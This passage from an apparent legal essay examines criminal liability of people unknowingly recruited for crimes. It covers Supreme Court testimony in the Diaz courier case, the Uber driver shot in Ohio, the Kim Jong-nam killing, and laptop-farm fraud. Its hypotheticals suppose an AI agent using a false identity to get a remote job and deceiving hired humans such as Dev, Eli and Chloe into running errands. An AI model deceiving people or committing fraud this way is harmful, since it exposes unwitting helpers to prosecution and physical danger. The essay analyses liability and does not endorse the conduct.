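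A federal rule of evidence bars experts in criminal trials from giving an opinion on whether "the defendant" had the mental state the offence requires. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Flood's testimony had not broken this rule. Justice Thomas reasoned that an opinion about all couriers would include Diaz, but an opinion about most couriers left the jury to decide whether she was in that majority.

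Justice Gorsuch, who dissented with Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought this distinction made no sense. Everyone agreed that Flood could not have said Diaz "most likely knew". Gorsuch couldn't see why Flood could say that most people exactly like her knew, when her knowledge was the only disputed question at trial. Prosecutors once called agents to testify that all couriers know, and stopped only after they were shown too many who didn't. He also saw a risk of circularity, because each conviction such testimony helps secure becomes part of the experience the next expert relies on.

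Gorsuch's warning about the danger is more persuasive than Thomas's distinction. "Most" could mean 51% or 99%, and jurors may well assume 99%. Even if 90% of couriers know they are carrying drugs, a jury that convicted every courier on that basis would be wrong about ten in every hundred. Still, as Gorsuch pointed out, the prosecutors had a good case without Flood's testimony because Diaz's story was so thin. Before her sentencing, she admitted that she had invented the boyfriend, smuggled drugs before, and volunteered for this trip. Her confession suggests that the jury reached the right verdict, but it doesn't show that using Flood's testimony was fair.

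Flood's reasons would be more useful in an AI case than his conclusion. They depend on how much an organiser would lose if an ignorant helper did something unexpected. Dev's photographs can be retaken for a few dollars and Eli's papers can be reprinted, so an agent has little reason to tell either man about the plan. By Flood's reasoning, most people who run such errands would know nothing about it. Money mules are often ignorant too, although a sum like the $180,000 in Ben's account might seem to put him with the drug couriers. A mule who believes in his employer may be less likely to steal the money than one who knows that its owner can't complain to the police.

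Justice Jackson agreed with Thomas, and wrote separately to emphasise that defendants can use this kind of evidence too. Eli's lawyer could call an expert to say that couriers seldom know what is in sealed envelopes. An expert on people hired by AI agents would have less evidence to draw on, because hardly any such cases exist. A judge could exclude that expert's testimony as unreliable, a safeguard that both Jackson and Gorsuch mention.

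### A driver sent to collect a package

Lo-Letha Toland-Hall, a 61-year-old Uber driver from Columbus, Ohio, was in almost the same position as Eli. In March 2024 a scammer called 81-year-old William Brock and demanded $12,000, supposedly to get a relative out of jail. According to My Columbus Magic's *Ohio Man Convicted in Fatal Uber Shooting of Black Woman*, the scammer threatened Brock's family and used the Uber app to send Toland-Hall to his house. She thought she was picking up an ordinary delivery.

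Brock assumed she was one of the criminals. According to Praise Charlotte's *Ohio Man Who Killed Black Uber Driver Convicted Of Murder*, he held her at gunpoint, took her phone and demanded to know who the scammers were, but she could not tell him. When she tried to get back into her car, he shot her, and he fired again as they struggled. She died in hospital.

The sheriff's office said that Brock and the driver both appeared to have been victims of the scam (CBS News' *Uber driver shot and killed by 81-year-old Ohio man*). Brock claimed self-defence, but a jury convicted him of murder, felonious assault and kidnapping. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 21 years to life in prison (the Dayton Daily News' *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver*, 2026). The county prosecutor said after the verdict that the scammers were still free.

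Toland-Hall had no warning sign to notice, because the job came through an app she used for work and nobody had told her about the phone calls. Brock knew about the threats and judged her as if she did too. Jurors with hindsight can make a milder version of the same mistake.

Her death also matters to the question of who should bear the risk of such plans. Most discussion of unwitting contributors concerns whether the law might wrongly punish them, but the organisers can also put them in physical danger. A victim or police officer who meets a courier may not know that the courier is innocent. A carelessness offence would not have protected Toland-Hall, who had not been careless. Only the organisers, or perhaps a platform that recognised the pattern of such orders, could have protected her.

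### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

On 13 February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. Prosecutors said the women smeared his face with VX, a nerve agent, and he died soon afterwards. According to Jung (2019), Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said North Korean agents had told them they were playing a prank for a reality show. If the women were telling the truth, the deception was much more extreme than any in the invoice fraud. Malaysia charged both with murder, which carried a mandatory death penalty.

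The women's story could have been true. They said that men they knew by false names had paid them to play similar tricks on strangers in the weeks before. Huong went back to the same airport two days after the killing, where police arrested her, and her lawyers said she had expected to film another prank. If she had known that she had killed someone there, she would have had good reason to stay away. It also seems unlikely that anyone would knowingly handle VX with bare hands, although the organisers might have told a willing killer that it was safe if she washed quickly.

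Security cameras supplied much of the evidence against them. DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial* mentions footage of Huong washing her hands after the attack and says that the evidence against Aisyah was weaker. Prosecutors could argue that Huong washed because she knew the substance was poisonous, but people also wash their hands after handling oil or lotion, and an organiser could have told her to do so without saying why. In August 2018 the trial judge, without deciding whether the women were guilty, ruled that there was enough evidence to require both to present a defence. He referred to a well-planned conspiracy with four North Koreans who had left the country.

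The trial ended without a verdict on what the two women knew. In March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, after Indonesia's government had lobbied for her release, as AP reported. The court refused to acquit her fully, so prosecutors could in theory charge her again if new evidence emerged (Free Malaysia Today's *Murder charge dropped against Indonesian in Jong Nam case* (2019)). Prosecutors at first refused to drop the charge against Huong. Three weeks later, after approaches from the Vietnamese embassy and her lawyers, they offered her a lesser charge of causing hurt by dangerous weapons or means. She pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, so she could go home in May (DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019)).

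The two outcomes don't establish that Huong knew more than Aisyah. The footage of Huong was clearer, but the Lowy Institute's *Making a murderer* argues that Malaysia put its relations with other states ahead of the details of the case. Huong's plea isn't good evidence of her knowledge either, because many innocent people would accept a conviction if, like her, they could be free within weeks and the alternative was a trial that might end in their execution.

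The plea also fits the prank story badly. Somebody who honestly thinks she is rubbing a harmless lotion on a stranger's face doesn't intend to hurt him. She may still be acting unlawfully, because touching an unwilling stranger like this would be a battery in England even as a joke. An English prosecutor who couldn't prove murder might therefore consider manslaughter, since rubbing any substance near somebody's eyes arguably carries an obvious risk of some harm. No similar charge is available against Dev and Eli, because they did nothing to anybody.

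Malaysia allowed the suspected North Korean handlers to leave in the days after the killing, and Huong became the only person convicted, according to AFP's *Kim Jong-nam Killing*. This is an example of the pressure on the police that Krook warns about. The two women did the physical act that killed Kim, so they were not prosecuted merely because they were within reach. But for two years only they faced the death penalty for a murder that, even on the prosecution's account, other people had planned.

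### Why the outcomes differ

Length of involvement explains part of the pattern. Chapman and the Wangs worked for years, and their tasks required them to handle false identities or sham companies repeatedly. Long involvement also gives a person more occasions to lie. Knoot lied to investigators and Chapman forged cheques. These were their own acts, so a prosecutor could use them without having to show what an organiser had said.

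Running only one errand protects a person less than this might suggest. The jury convicted Diaz on evidence of one trip, without knowing that she had made others. Jewell's conviction also came from one drive across the border. Both had a great deal of contraband in the car and gave poor accounts of how they came to be driving it, and this counted against them. Eli has a better account and is carrying nothing valuable.

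There is also little evidence that courts will acquit someone who ran one deceptive errand. Toland-Hall died before anyone could have considered charging her, although the authorities plainly thought she was innocent. Aisyah went free without an acquittal, possibly for diplomatic reasons. The clearest cases of ignorance seldom reach court because the police see that the person knew nothing and let them go. Later unwitting contributors therefore have few judgments to rely on.

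In nearly all of these cases, somebody else had intended the crime. The organisers were often out of reach, like the eight other defendants indicted in the Wang case, who were still at large when the two men were sentenced. Such organisers resemble Krook's unknown user, so these cases are much less useful for understanding liability when an AI agent's owner wanted nothing illegal.

Chapman, both Wangs, Travis and his two co-defendants all pleaded guilty to conspiracy, as did Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian sentenced to 60 months for selling stolen identities to the programmers (US Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*). Each had human partners. If instead an AI agent with an innocent owner got a remote job under a false name and hired Chloe to keep the laptop running, prosecutors probably couldn't charge her with conspiracy, even if she knew exactly what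 the agent was doing. Convicting her of the fraud itself would be easier if, like Chapman, she had forged a cheque or lied to the employer than if she had only left a machine switched on.
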